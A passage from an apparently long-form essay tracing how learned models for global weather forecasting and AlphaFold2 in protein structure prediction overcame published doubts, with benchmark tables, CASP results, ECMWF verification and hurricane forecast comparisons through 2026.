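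Nobody could draw a proper trend line from such studies, because each used its own region, data and scores. When Rasp and colleagues released WeatherBench in February 2020, they described only four earlier studies of global medium-range forecasting with neural networks. WeatherBench provided ERA5 data on three grids, the finest about 1.4°, and scored every model on the same two years. Rasp and colleagues also trained a simple five-layer convolutional network as a baseline. Its three-day Z500 error was 626 m²/s² when it forecast the three days in a single step. When it forecast in six-hour steps, the error was 1,114 m²/s², worse than assuming no change in the weather.

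Rasp and colleagues also addressed the shortage of data. If a new weather situation arises only once a day, ERA5's hourly maps amount to about 15,000 independent examples. They wrote that it was hard to tell without trying whether this was enough, which was a more careful answer than most others from 2020.

### Rasp and Thuerey's record

Rasp and Thuerey set a new record on the benchmark later in 2020.

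| Forecast of Z500 | RMSE at 3 days (m²/s²) | RMSE at 5 days (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 626 | 757 |
| IFS on a grid of about 310 km | 489 | 743 |
| Weyn and colleagues, 2020 | 373 | 611 |
| Rasp and Thuerey, best at each range | 268 | 499 |
| IFS on a grid of about 210 km | 268 | 463 |
| Operational IFS | 154 | 334 |

At three days, the previous best error was 373, which was 219 higher than the operational IFS's. They lowered it by 105, closing about 48% of the gap. At five days, they closed 112 of the 277-point gap, or about 40%.

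The progress was real, but a little smaller than the table suggests. No single network achieved both scores. The 268 came from a network that could forecast only three days ahead, while the network that scored 499 took the length of the forecast as an extra input and had a three-day error of 284. That second network closed about 40% of the gap at both ranges. It also had an easier task than the Washington model, which had to feed its own output back in every six hours. The forecasts were also blurry, and the five-day rainfall maps contained no extreme events.

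They used a ResNet, another type of network from image recognition, in which each block of layers only adds a correction to what it receives. They trained it first on 150 years of weather from a climate simulation and then on ERA5. Without the simulated weather, the three-day error was 314 instead of 268, so the extra training accounted for nearly half of the improvement over the Washington model. A network trained only on simulated weather had an error of 323 on the real atmosphere. The sceptics were right that more data would help, but physics-based models could supply some of it.

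Rasp and Thuerey then asked what finer grids and larger networks might achieve. They could not easily test this directly, so they tried coarser grids and smaller networks and measured how much skill they lost. Forecasts got worse when they trained on grids of 11.25° and 22.5° instead of 5.6°, which suggested that finer grids would help. They also reduced the network's width in three steps, each removing about three quarters of its parameters. Larger networks did better, but the gains shrank with size, and a widening gap between training and test scores showed that they were overfitting more, or memorising the training data. Rasp and Thuerey inferred that skill probably had a ceiling for a given amount of data.

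This was a fair reading of the results, but the test was narrow. The researchers changed the grid and the network size separately, and used the same safeguards against overfitting at every size, although larger networks usually need stronger ones. Every network also forecast three days ahead in a single step, which makes overfitting worse. The results therefore suggested a limit on how well this setup could perform, and a different setup might have a higher limit.

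The experiment used very little computation, which deserved more attention than it got. Training one of these models took about a day on a single consumer graphics card. A company that ran a hundred such cards for a month could have used about 3,000 times as much computation. The best learned weather model in 2020 was a very small project by the standards of AI research, and nobody knew what a large one would produce.

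### The hardest proteins

CASP gave protein scientists a longer and more reliable record. Its most useful signal was that scores on the hardest proteins, those without a usable template, had been rising since about 2014, but the long plateau in overall scores hid this.

Pearce and Zhang (2021), in *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, measured the accuracy of predicted structures with the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 means the model has the right overall shape, and a score above about 0.91 means it is roughly as good as a structure from a low- to medium-resolution experiment. For each protein, they took the best of the models that groups had submitted as their first choice, then averaged the scores across proteins.

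Contact prediction improved even faster. Assessors measure it by taking a program's most confident predictions of which amino acids touch despite lying far apart on the chain, and counting how many are correct. They check one prediction for every five amino acids in the protein, or 30 for a protein of 150.

| CASP round | Correct contacts, best group | TM-score, hardest proteins | TM-score, other proteins |
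|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | – | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 2014 | 27% | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 2016 | 47% | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 2018 | 74% | 0.65 | 0.83 |

The contact figure for 2016 comes from *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13* (Shrestha, Fajardo and colleagues), which used a slightly different set of proteins. The CASP13 assessors Abriata and Dal Peraro judged the hard proteins in the 2016 and 2018 rounds to be about equally difficult, so easier proteins do not explain the rise between those years.

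Deep learning first appeared in CASP's contact predictions in 2012, according to *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019). Several early deep networks were no better than simpler programs, partly because their input covered only a small window around each pair of amino acids. In 2017 Jinbo Xu's group treated the whole contact map as one image and used a ResNet with about 60 layers, which far outperformed the other methods. Three years later Rasp and Thuerey set their weather record with the same family of networks. Someone who followed both fields could have seen that a design from image recognition worked well on two quite different scientific problems.

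The first AlphaFold extended this approach in 2018 with a much deeper ResNet of 220 blocks. For each pair of amino acids, it estimated the probability of many possible distances between them. In earlier rounds, GDT scores had fallen sharply as proteins got harder. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) recalled in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that the best models in 2018 stayed above 60 even for the hardest proteins. Academic groups were not far behind. Hou and colleagues, mostly at the University of Missouri, also used convolutional networks and came third out of 98 entrants.

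Other academic groups quickly adopted distance prediction. The program trRosetta also predicted the angles between pairs of amino acids, because distances alone cannot distinguish a structure from its mirror image. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Improving protein tertiary structure prediction by deep learning and distance prediction*, rebuilt the Missouri system around a new distance predictor. By 2020, about two years after the first AlphaFold, other groups had overtaken it, and automatic servers did about as well as the best entrants of 2018.

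### Extending the lines

A forecaster at the end of 2018 could have extended these trends. The TM-score on the hardest proteins had risen by 0.09 in each of the last two rounds. At that rate, it would reach 0.74 in 2020, 0.83 in 2022, and experimental accuracy around 2024. A trend line starting in 2006 is half as steep. It gives 0.70 in 2020, 0.74 in 2022, and experimental accuracy around 2030.

The last three scores lie exactly on a straight line, but three points are too few to show how reliable that line is. The past variation in gains is a better guide to the uncertainty. Gains averaged about 0.02 per round from 2006 to 2014, then jumped to 0.09. A next gain between 0.02 and twice the recent rate would put the 2020 score between 0.67 and 0.83. AlphaFold2 scored 0.84, just above this range, while the best models from all other groups averaged 0.69, close to the 0.70 on the slower line.

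The contact scores had the steepest trend but were the worst guide. They had risen by about 24 percentage points per round, so a straight line gives 98% for 2020, and a curve that levels off towards 100% gives about 89%. The best group reached 75%, almost the same as in 2018, although the proteins were probably harder. The predicted structures improved more in that round than in any other.

For weather, someone predicting progress at the end of 2020 had only two serious models on the same benchmark, too few to show the shape of a trend. The following table gives three extrapolations, based on one improvement a year like the step from Weyn and colleagues to Rasp and Thuerey.

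| Assumption for 2021 and 2022 | 3-day RMSE in 2022 | 5-day RMSE in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The error falls by the same amount each year | 58 | 275 |
| The error falls by the same percentage each year | 138 | 333 |
| The gap to the IFS shrinks by the same percentage each year | 185 | 393 |
| For comparison: operational IFS, 2017–2018 | 154 | 334 |

The first assumption is absurd by 2023, when the three-day error would reach zero. Under the third, a learned model could never overtake the IFS, because it would only ever close part of the remaining gap. A forecaster who thinks in terms of "closing the gap" therefore rules out overtaking before looking at any data. The second assumption puts learned models slightly ahead of the IFS at three days in 2022 and almost exactly level at five, which is close to what happened.

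That match is partly luck. Rasp and Thuerey's improvement came about five months after the Washington model, not a year, and at that pace the same calculation would have put the crossing in 2021. The IFS would also have kept improving. At a gain of about a day per decade, its three-day error might have fallen by another 25 or so by 2022, which would delay the crossing until 2023.

The Washington group's record shows why none of these lines should be trusted too much. Its deficit had halved from four days to two, so a straight line would have reached zero by 2021, and further halving would have left half a day in 2022. But *Can Deep Learning Replace Current Numerical Weather Prediction Models?*, an October 2021 talk by Durran, Weyn and colleagues, included a chart that still showed a gap of about three days to ECMWF. The chart compared ensembles instead of single forecasts, so its figure is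 not exactly comparable with the earlier ones. Even so, someone who checked on the group that autumn would have thought progress had stopped, only four months before Ryan Keisler's breakthrough.

At the end of 2020, a sensible forecaster would have given a wide range of dates for when learned models would match the IFS on Z500, from 2021 to well after 2030. It would have been easy to defend a probability between 20% and 50% that this would happen by the end of 2022, but hard to defend one near 0% or 100%.

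### Untried designs and new teams

Slow progress on a benchmark can mean that the problem is hard or that few people are working on it. For weather, there were only four earlier studies by early 2020, so a lack of researchers was at least as plausible an explanation as difficulty.

Researchers had not yet tried many promising experiments. Rasp and Thuerey used a grid of 32 by 64 points, while the full ERA5 grid has about 500 times as many. WeatherBench's list of designs worth trying included U-Nets and ResNets, and researchers had set records with both by the end of the year. The list did not include the graph networks later used by Keisler and GraphCast, or the transformers used in Pangu-Weather.

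One missing experiment was to train a large network over several forecast steps. The Washington group had trained its small network this way so that its forecasts stayed stable. Rasp and Thuerey had a much larger network, but wrote that training it this way would quickly become too expensive. A richer team could have tried it without any new idea. Similarly, before CASP13, two leading protein groups each had half of a better method.

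Early scores could also make a promising design look like a dead end. In 2018, networks that predicted a protein's structure directly from its sequence did badly. They typically predicted the angles at each link of the chain, and a small error in one angle can move everything after it far out of place. DeepMind had tried such a network for CASP13, found that it placed distant parts of the chain poorly, and used it only to generate short fragments. Two years later, AlphaFold2 also predicted the structure directly, but it predicted a position and orientation for each amino acid, so an error in one place no longer had to spread along the chain.

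The scores were even less informative about who would join in. Universities and ECMWF had run almost all the weather experiments, mostly on one or two graphics cards. There were a few signs of interest from technology companies. Rich Caruana, who worked on the Washington models, was at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft provided computing power for the 2020 model. In March 2020 Google researchers published MetNet, a network for forecasting rain a few hours ahead, and Rasp and Thuerey cited it as a precedent for their own model that takes the forecast length as an input. None of this showed whether a company would spend thousands of times more on a global forecast.

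In protein prediction, the new team had already competed, but only once, which was not enough to establish a trend.

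## The blind and head-to-head tests that overturned the doubts

DeepMind entered CASP for the second time in 2020, and its new program, AlphaFold2, predicted most of the test proteins about as accurately as an experiment could have measured them. No single test settled the question for weather. Between February 2022 and December 2023, five learned models overtook physics-based forecasting in stages, starting with the main American model and ending with ECMWF's ensemble. The protein result was easier to trust, because CASP's organisers ran the test on structures that entrants could not look up. The weather modellers tested their own models on past weather and chose how to score them. Only a check by ECMWF, which owned the rival model, showed how much of their lead was real.

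### CASP14

CASP14 kept the blind design of earlier rounds and used 52 proteins and protein complexes. Entrants usually had three weeks to respond, while automatic servers had 72 hours. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, 97 research groups from 19 countries submitted more than 67,000 predictions. The organisers split the proteins into 96 parts for scoring and sorted these by how closely they resembled any known structure.

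AlphaFold2's median GDT score was 92.4. Experimental structures also contain errors, so a score of 100 is practically impossible, and the organisers treat scores above about 90 as competitive with experiment. Jumper, Evans and colleagues counted 58 of 92 protein parts above that level (*Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, 2021).

The hardest proteins had no detectable resemblance to any known structure. About 30% of the best predictions for these proteins scored above 90 and 75% scored at least 80, so the median was in the eighties. Nearly all of these predictions were AlphaFold2's, since other teams beat it on only four targets in the whole round. In 2018 the best predictions for the hardest proteins had scored a little above 60.

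CASP ranks groups by adding up how many standard deviations above the average their predictions score on each target. AlphaFold2 scored 244.0 and the runner-up 90.8. (*Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* identifies the runner-up as David Baker's group and gives its score as 92.1.) *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a typical error in the backbone's position of 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

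Some assessors wondered whether the leading group had cheated. Lupas and colleagues, who were on the assessment team, could check this using a receptor from a microbe's cell membrane. They had good X-ray data for the receptor but had been unable to work out its structure for almost ten years. An X-ray detector records how bright each scattered wave is but not its phase, meaning where its peaks and troughs fall, and the structure cannot be calculated without both. Only a model that is already close to the true shape can supply the missing phases.

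The assessors added the receptor to the test while its structure was still unsolved, so the answer could not have leaked. AlphaFold2's predictions made it easy to solve. Those predictions scored about 80, against about 55 for the next best groups, whose models had the right overall fold but too many local errors to be useful.

One receptor is a small sample, but Jumper and colleagues later tested AlphaFold2 on 3,144 protein chains that had no close relative in its training data and whose structures had become public after the cut-off for that data. The median error was 1.46 Å. This was higher than at CASP partly because the test scored whole chains, where a small mistake in how two parts fit together moves many atoms.

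DeepMind had also competed in the category that allows human help. Its researchers intervened little, but their help made a large difference for one very long protein, an enzyme that copies genetic material. The program's first predictions for nine parts of this protein had an average GDT of 67, which the researchers raised to 85 by cutting up the sequence and reassembling the pieces. They then retrained the network on longer stretches of protein, and the new version reached 87 without human help.

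Some of AlphaFold2's remaining apparent errors may have come from the crystals used in the experiments. One assessor examined 105 amino acids where the best predictions and the experiments disagreed, and found that 64 lay close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. The crystal had probably pushed these 64 out of their natural position.

### How AlphaFold2 differed from the first AlphaFold

*Before and after AlphaFold2* describes the separate stages of the first AlphaFold. A convolutional network used statistics from related protein sequences to estimate the distance between every pair of amino acids and the likely angles of the chain. The program combined these estimates into a kind of energy function for that one protein, then gradually adjusted the chain until the energy stopped falling. Training improved the distance estimates but not this final stage, which could only find a compromise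 when the estimates contradicted one another.

AlphaFold2 goes from sequence to structure in one network:

1. The program searches databases for related sequences and sets them out in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each amino acid. The network receives this table itself instead of statistics about it. It also keeps a second table, with an entry for every pair of amino acids.
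2. A part of the network called the Evoformer revises both tables 48 times. Correlated changes in the sequences alter the pair table, and the pair table alters how much weight the network gives to different parts of the sequences. An early guess about the shape can therefore change how the network interprets the evolutionary evidence.
3. The Evoformer revises the pair table in triangles. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so the network uses two sides of each triangle to correct the third. This removes many of the contradictions that the first AlphaFold left to its last stage.
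4. A structure module then places the amino acids in space. It treats each one as a small rigid body that can move and turn freely, and starts with all of them at the same point. For a while it ignores the fact that they form a chain, so it can correct each region separately.
5. The program feeds the result back into the network and repeats the whole process several times. Some proteins reach the right shape early. The prediction for ORF8, a coronavirus protein, changed several times and needed almost the full depth of the network.

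Because every step belongs to the same network, training can use errors in the final atom positions to adjust the parameters in every step. The DeepMind team also trained on proteins of unknown structure. They had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept its most confident predictions, and trained a new network on these together with the real structures. This made the new network considerably more accurate.

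AlphaFold2 calculates physical forces explicitly only at the end, to remove small clashes between atoms, and this doesn't improve its GDT. CASP's organisers had added a contest for refining rough models in 2008 because they thought atomic accuracy would require simulating the interactions between atoms. After CASP14 they concluded that this assumption was probably wrong. Only four refinement methods made their starting models better on average, and none came close to the accuracy of AlphaFold2's direct predictions.

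### Five weather models in two years

Ryan Keisler built the first of the five weather models without institutional backing. *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (Keisler, 2022) represents each state of the atmosphere with six variables at 13 heights on a 1° grid, or about 5 million numbers. That is 50 to 2,000 times as many as the best learned models of 2020 had predicted. The network gathers this information onto 5,882 points spread evenly over the globe. Each point then exchanges information with its neighbours in nine rounds, and the network converts the result into the predicted change at every grid point over the next six hours. Like Dueben and Bauer's local network of 2018, it applies one local rule everywhere.

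In tests on 2020 weather outside the tropics, Keisler's network generally beat GFS, the main American model, but was slightly less accurate than ECMWF's model. It was as accurate on years it had not trained on as on its training years. Rasp and Thuerey had seen their networks memorise the training data and had concluded that there was too little of it. Keisler used the same reanalysis and a network of similar size, but had it forecast in six-hour steps on a much finer grid, and it did not memorise the data. This suggests that Rasp and Thuerey's design had caused much of the problem.

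A week later, the chip-maker NVIDIA and several American laboratories and universities released *FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022), the first model trained on ERA5's full 0.25° grid, which has 16 times as many points as Keisler's. The network divides the map into small patches, converts the pattern of patches into waves of different lengths, adjusts the waves and converts them back. Since each wave spans the whole map, the network can link distant places in a single step without using too much memory.

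FourCastNet roughly matched the IFS for three days and then fell behind. Its five-day Z500 error was 484.5 m²/s², hardly better than the 499 that Rasp and Thuerey had achieved on a grid with about 1/500 as many points, so a finer grid was not enough. Pathak and colleagues trained their network on at most two steps in a row, while Keisler had used up to twelve, which may explain some of the difference.

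In November 2022 a team at Huawei released Pangu-Weather, the first learned model to beat the IFS across the board in its own tests. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Pangu-Weather* that the model "ends the debate" about whether AI could surpass NWP. They made two main changes. FourCastNet had treated the atmosphere as a stack of flat maps, but Pangu-Weather uses a transformer, a type of network developed for language, on three-dimensional blocks of air. It also combines four networks with different time steps, so a 56-hour forecast takes two 24-hour steps, one 6-hour step and two 1-hour steps. A seven-day forecast needs only seven steps, compared with 28 for FourCastNet, so errors have fewer chances to build up.

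The journal version, *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023), reports a five-day Z500 error of 296.7, 11% lower than the IFS's 333.7. Most other scores improved by about 10%. Accuracy was still rising when the team ran out of computing time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had already learned all it could from 40 years of data.

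Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed in December. It passes information between neighbouring points, as Keisler's network does. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) also added long-distance links, so that information can cross an ocean in a few exchanges. They trained it on gradually longer forecasts, from six hours up to three days. They then compared it with HRES, the IFS's single high-resolution forecast, on 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast length up to ten days. GraphCast did better on 90.3% of them, and its Z500 errors were 7% to 14% lower than those of HRES.

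Most of the comparisons GraphCast lost were in the stratosphere, where Lam and colleagues had given errors little weight in training. With the two highest levels excluded, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining comparisons. This may be the source of the "over 99%" in ECMWF's anniversary history, which doesn't mention the exclusion.

Each of the four models produced a single forecast, but weather centres rely increasingly on ensembles. An ensemble made by running GraphCast many times from slightly different starting states beat ENS, ECMWF's 50-member ensemble, on only 27% of scores. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) instead used diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. The model starts from random noise and, given the two most recent states of the atmosphere, refines the noise in stages into a plausible state 12 hours ahead. Different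 noise produces a different forecast, so the model can generate as many as forecasters want.

Price and colleagues compared two ensembles, GenCast and ENS, using a score that rewards putting high probability close to what happens and penalises vagueness and overconfidence. GenCast beat ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 targets, for forecasts up to 15 days. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) calls GenCast the first learned model to significantly outperform ENS at high resolution, but notes that the original test started from reanalysis, not from the data that forecasters have on the day.

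| Model | Grid | Time step | Training hardware | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler, February 2022 | 1° | 6 hours | 1 A100 for 5.5 days | 5.5 |
| FourCastNet, February 2022 | 0.25° | 6 hours | 64 A100s for 16 hours | 43 |
| Pangu-Weather, November 2022 | 0.25° | 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours | 192 V100s for 16 days per network | 12,300 |
| GraphCast, December 2022 | 0.25° | 6 hours | 32 TPU v4s for four weeks | 900 |
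| GenCast, December 2023 | 0.25° | 12 hours | – | – |

The A100 and V100 are NVIDIA graphics processors, and the TPU v4 is a Google chip. They differ in speed, so the last column is only a rough guide.

Keisler's final training run cost about $370. That figure excludes many smaller experiments that came before it, but the whole project was still far below the scale of a supercomputer. Keisler also trained over several forecast steps, which Rasp and Thuerey had considered too computationally demanding for a large network. One processor was enough because it had more memory than theirs and Keisler used a standard technique that saves memory by doing some extra calculation.

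More hardware didn't reliably produce a better forecast either. FourCastNet used about eight times as many chip-days as Keisler's model and fell well behind the IFS by day five. In August 2022, Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues reported in another paper called *FourCastNet* that they had trained the model in 67 minutes on 3,072 graphics processors. This was a feat of engineering, but it didn't close the gap with the best physics-based forecasts.

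The models that did beat the IFS used far more computing power than Keisler's, but that much was not strictly necessary. In 2026, Subramanian and colleagues trained a plain network that matched GraphCast after about eight chip-days, though they had the benefit of several more years of experience.

### Blurring and fresher data

Meteorologists had two good reasons to distrust the 2022 results. Some of the improvement in RMSE might have come from blurring the forecasts. The models also started from ERA5, which includes observations that a forecaster would not have had in time.

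Lam and colleagues tested the effect of blurring by smoothing each model's forecasts with the filter that would lower its RMSE the most, then comparing the two models again. GraphCast's share of wins fell only from 90.3% to 88.0%. GenCast avoids blurring because each of its forecasts is one possible outcome, not an average. Even 15 days ahead, its maps contain about as much fine detail as ERA5's.

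ERA5 is made after the event, so its estimate of the weather at midnight uses observations made up to nine hours later, while the starting state for HRES uses observations from only the next three hours. A learned model that starts from ERA5 at midnight therefore has six extra hours of observations. The IFS's Z500 error is 154 at three days and 334 at five, so it grows by about 90 a day, or roughly 22 in six hours. Pangu-Weather's five-day error was 37 lower than the IFS's, and more than half of that difference could, in principle, have come from the later observations.

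Keisler made a rough correction by treating each forecast as if it had started six hours later, so that an error 24 hours ahead counted as an error 18 hours ahead. Lam and colleagues started GraphCast only at 06:00 and 18:00 UTC, when ERA5 uses observations from only three hours ahead, as HRES does. Bi and colleagues had scored both models against ERA5, which differs slightly from the IFS's own starting state, so the IFS had an error before its forecast began. To remove this unfairness, Lam and colleagues scored each model against its own later analyses. Price and colleagues used similar rules for GenCast, which left ENS with up to two hours more information than GenCast.

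### ECMWF runs the models itself

In early 2023 ECMWF became the first weather centre to run these models in real time from its own operational analysis and publish the forecasts on its public charts. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues then compared Pangu-Weather with the IFS in detail, mainly for the summer of 2022 and the following winter. Both models started from the same state, so neither had fresher data.

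In winter, Pangu-Weather's forecasts more than three days ahead had about the same errors as the IFS's across the northern hemisphere, both for Z500 and for temperature about 1.5 km up. Bi and colleagues had reported a 10% lead over the IFS for 2018. Some of that lead had probably come from fresher data and from scoring the IFS against ERA5, but ECMWF had also improved the IFS in the meantime. Under fair conditions, Pangu-Weather still kept most of its advance over earlier learned models such as FourCastNet, whose five-day error had been 45% higher than the IFS's a year before.

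Blurring could not explain this. The ECMWF team measured how strongly each model's forecasts departed from the average weather for the season, because a blurred forecast departs less. By this measure, Pangu-Weather's forecasts departed about as much as the IFS's and didn't become noticeably smoother as the forecast went on. They lost some small-scale detail, which contributes little to the overall score. The team found a similar result when it compared the forecasts with thermometer readings from European weather stations, which don't depend on any model's analysis.

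Starting from ERA5 was a slight handicap in this test. For about the first four days, Pangu-Weather generally did better when it started from ECMWF's operational analysis, which has a finer grid and uses a newer version of the IFS. The comparison slightly favours the operational analysis because the team also scored the forecasts against it.

One of Pangu-Weather's most striking results did not hold up. Bi and colleagues had reported an average error of 120 km in the position of tropical cyclones three days ahead, against 162 km for HRES, though they admitted that the comparison was somewhat unfair because the two models started from different data. When ECMWF repeated the test on the 2018 season with the same starting data for both models, the difference in their errors was not statistically significant. Pangu-Weather also made cyclones too weak. Of 107 cyclones observed that year, 86 still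 appeared in the IFS's forecasts five days ahead, but only 61 in Pangu-Weather's. Its forecasts also drifted, with an average error that kept growing in the same direction while the IFS's levelled off.

ECMWF concludes in its anniversary history that blurring and fresher data contributed to the published gains but did not fully account for them. This is credible because ECMWF had spent decades building the model that was losing its lead. However, the detailed study covers only Pangu-Weather, and it is stronger evidence that Pangu-Weather matched ECMWF's model on large-scale weather than that it was clearly better.

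### How long the doubts lasted

The table below shows the months from each published doubt to the first matching result, independent confirmation, and routine use. For weather, the first matching result is Pangu-Weather in November 2022, the confirmation is ECMWF's study in July 2023, and routine use begins in February 2025, when ECMWF put its own learned model into service. For proteins, CASP14 supplied both the result and the confirmation in November 2020, and routine use begins in July 2021, when DeepMind published the method and the code.

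| Doubt | Published | First matching result | Independent confirmation | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueben and Bauer | October 2018 | 49 months | 57 months | 76 months |
| Palmer | June 2020 | 29 months | 37 months | 56 months |
| Rasp and Thuerey | August 2020 | 27 months | 35 months | 54 months |
| Chantry and colleagues | February 2021 | 21 months | 29 months | 48 months |
| Schultz and colleagues | February 2021 | 21 months | 29 months | 48 months |
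| AlQuraishi (proteins) | December 2018 | 23 months | 23 months | 31 months |

The weather figures get smaller down the table only because the later doubts were closer to the same events, so they don't show that the later authors were worse judges. The figures also depend on which event is used. If Keisler's network came close enough to ECMWF's model to count, every weather figure in the first column of intervals would be nine months shorter. Palmer's prediction was about forecasts seven to ten days ahead, and Pangu-Weather's main results stop at seven days, so GraphCast is a better test of it. Using GraphCast adds a month to Palmer's figure.

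Schultz and colleagues' remark about "fundamental breakthroughs" referred to the whole forecasting workflow, so their row needs the most care. Bi and colleagues quoted the remark and announced that the breakthrough had come much earlier than expected, but by December 2026, 70 months after the remark, no global system that learns from observations alone had matched NWP.

Independent confirmation took eight months for weather forecasting but was immediate for protein structure prediction, because it was part of the CASP test. Protein predictions also came into routine use sooner, because a biologist can try a predicted structure the day it becomes available, while a weather centre has to be sure that a new system will work every day.

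### Old ingredients and new ones

When Schultz and colleagues published their review in February 2021, nearly everything in Keisler's model already existed. ERA5 was public, and the A100 GPU had been on sale since 2020. The Washington group had shown in 2020 that training over several steps kept forecasts stable. The same year, researchers had used graph networks to simulate fluids and other physical systems, and Keisler named such work as the strongest reason for choosing that design. Keisler mostly added design choices, such as predicting far more variables and scaling each error by how much that variable normally changes in three hours. Keisler considered the scaling one of the most important decisions, but no clean experiment isolated its effect.

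Forecasting at the level of the American model was therefore probably feasible by early 2021, a year before anyone did it. It is less clear whether anyone could have beaten the IFS by then. Pangu-Weather ran on V100s, the same kind of processor that the Washington group had used in 2020, but it used 192 of them. The image-recognition transformer that it adapted came out in the spring of 2021, just after the review. As *ArchesWeatherGen* points out, designers of weather networks have usually borrowed from computer vision and then added features to suit a three-dimensional atmosphere on a sphere. The additions in Pangu-Weather and GraphCast were new but well within the reach of a skilled team.

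AlphaFold2 needed more invention. *Starting at Go* lists the older ingredients, including aligned sequences, coevolution and structural templates, all of which biologists had used for years. The DeepMind team also borrowed from other areas of AI. They trained the network to fill in hidden parts of its input, a technique from language models, and fed results back through the network in a way that resembled earlier work on images. But the two-way exchange of information between sequences and pairs of amino acids, the corrections in triangles and the free-floating amino acids were new designs for this problem.

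Jumper and colleagues found that their network could reach high accuracy when trained on experimental structures alone, without the 350,000 extra sequences. The database of known structures was therefore already large enough for AlphaFold2 in December 2018, but the method had not yet been developed. AlQuraishi had been right that progress at that speed would take new ideas, and DeepMind came up with them in less than two years.

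## Which doubts still hold: evidence from daily use and later tests

Standard scores average over the whole year and the whole globe. Most of that weather is ordinary, so a model can beat the IFS on Z500 and still fail in storms and heatwaves, when people most need a forecast. Since 2023, weather centres have begun using learned models for daily forecasts, and researchers have tested them on hurricanes and record temperatures. The results have refuted some of the original doubts and narrowed others. They conflict most about weather more extreme than any in the training data, which had become Palmer's main worry by 2024. In protein science, the remaining doubts are mostly about problems that AlphaFold2 was not designed to solve.

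### Daily service

ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), has produced a single forecast in routine service since February 2025 and an ensemble since July 2025. The US weather service began running a learned global model built on GraphCast, along with an ensemble, in December 2025. Both centres still run their physics-based models, and the learned models start from a physics-based analysis.

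Daily use has resolved two practical doubts raised from 2018 to 2021, that networks would be too unstable to run and that they would be a poor investment. It is also a stricter test than the experiments of 2022, which tested networks on past weather, because a forecast published in advance can't use observations of the weather it predicts.

### Two hurricane seasons

The best public record of live forecasts comes from hurricanes. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. After each season, it checks these forecasts, and those from the main computer models, against its best reconstruction of what each storm did. Its forecasters first used learned models in real time in 2025, including one that Google DeepMind had trained specially on tropical cyclones.

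Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, measured the distance between the forecast and actual positions of each storm's centre. In the Atlantic, the official forecasts were off by an average of 37 km after 12 hours and 300 km after five days. They beat the usual blends of several models, but the average of DeepMind's ensemble was slightly more accurate from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the National Hurricane Center set accuracy records at several forecast ranges, and DeepMind's average also excelled from two to five days ahead.

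DeepMind had no advantage from fresher data. NHC publishes its forecast three hours after the nominal start time, before most global models have finished running, so the comparison used an earlier run of each model, shifted to the storm's current position. But NHC's forecasters could see DeepMind's forecasts before issuing their own, so the official forecast was not independent of DeepMind's. The Atlantic sample was also smaller than usual, with 240 NHC forecasts instead of about 325, although three of the hurricanes reached Category 5. DeepMind's model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms.

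DeepMind's lead over NHC grew in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports scores compiled up to 6 September by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than NHC's official ones in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, by as much as 30% at five days.

In October, Hurricane Isaias hit the Florida panhandle. The physics-based ensembles from Europe and the United States had predicted a landfall too far west and at least a day too late. DeepMind's ensemble predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, according to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026). The learned ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service also predicted the storm's track much more accurately than their physics-based counterparts. These figures are preliminary and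 cover one storm, but they agree with the scores for the season.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) puts the gain at more than a day, so a three-day forecast is now as good as a two-day forecast from earlier models. That estimate comes from storms in 2023 and 2024. The people who check DeepMind's hurricane forecasts are not entirely independent of the company, since Cangialosi, Martinez and Franklin co-wrote its paper in *Nature*. This is a smaller concern because the scores measure the distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions, which leaves little room for opinion.

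Forecasters need more than a small average error. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) describes how the members of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble can separate into distinct clusters. If half the members predict that a storm will hit Louisiana and half predict Florida, their average points to Alabama, which no member predicts. Forecasts also need to be steady, because people can't reverse an evacuation every six hours. Lowry notes that DeepMind had by far the lowest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, but that its early forecasts shifted much more than NHC's. NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to avoid such shifts.

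### How strong a storm will be

Learned models have been much worse at predicting a cyclone's strength than its path. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) tested ECMWF's AIFS on 70 storms from 2025. The model's forecasts of maximum wind speed were off by an average of 28.9 knots (54 km/h) and averaged 28.8 knots too low, so nearly every error was an underestimate. The errors were largest, at 71 knots, during rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. With an error that large, a forecast could show a 130-knot Category 4 hurricane as a tropical storm.

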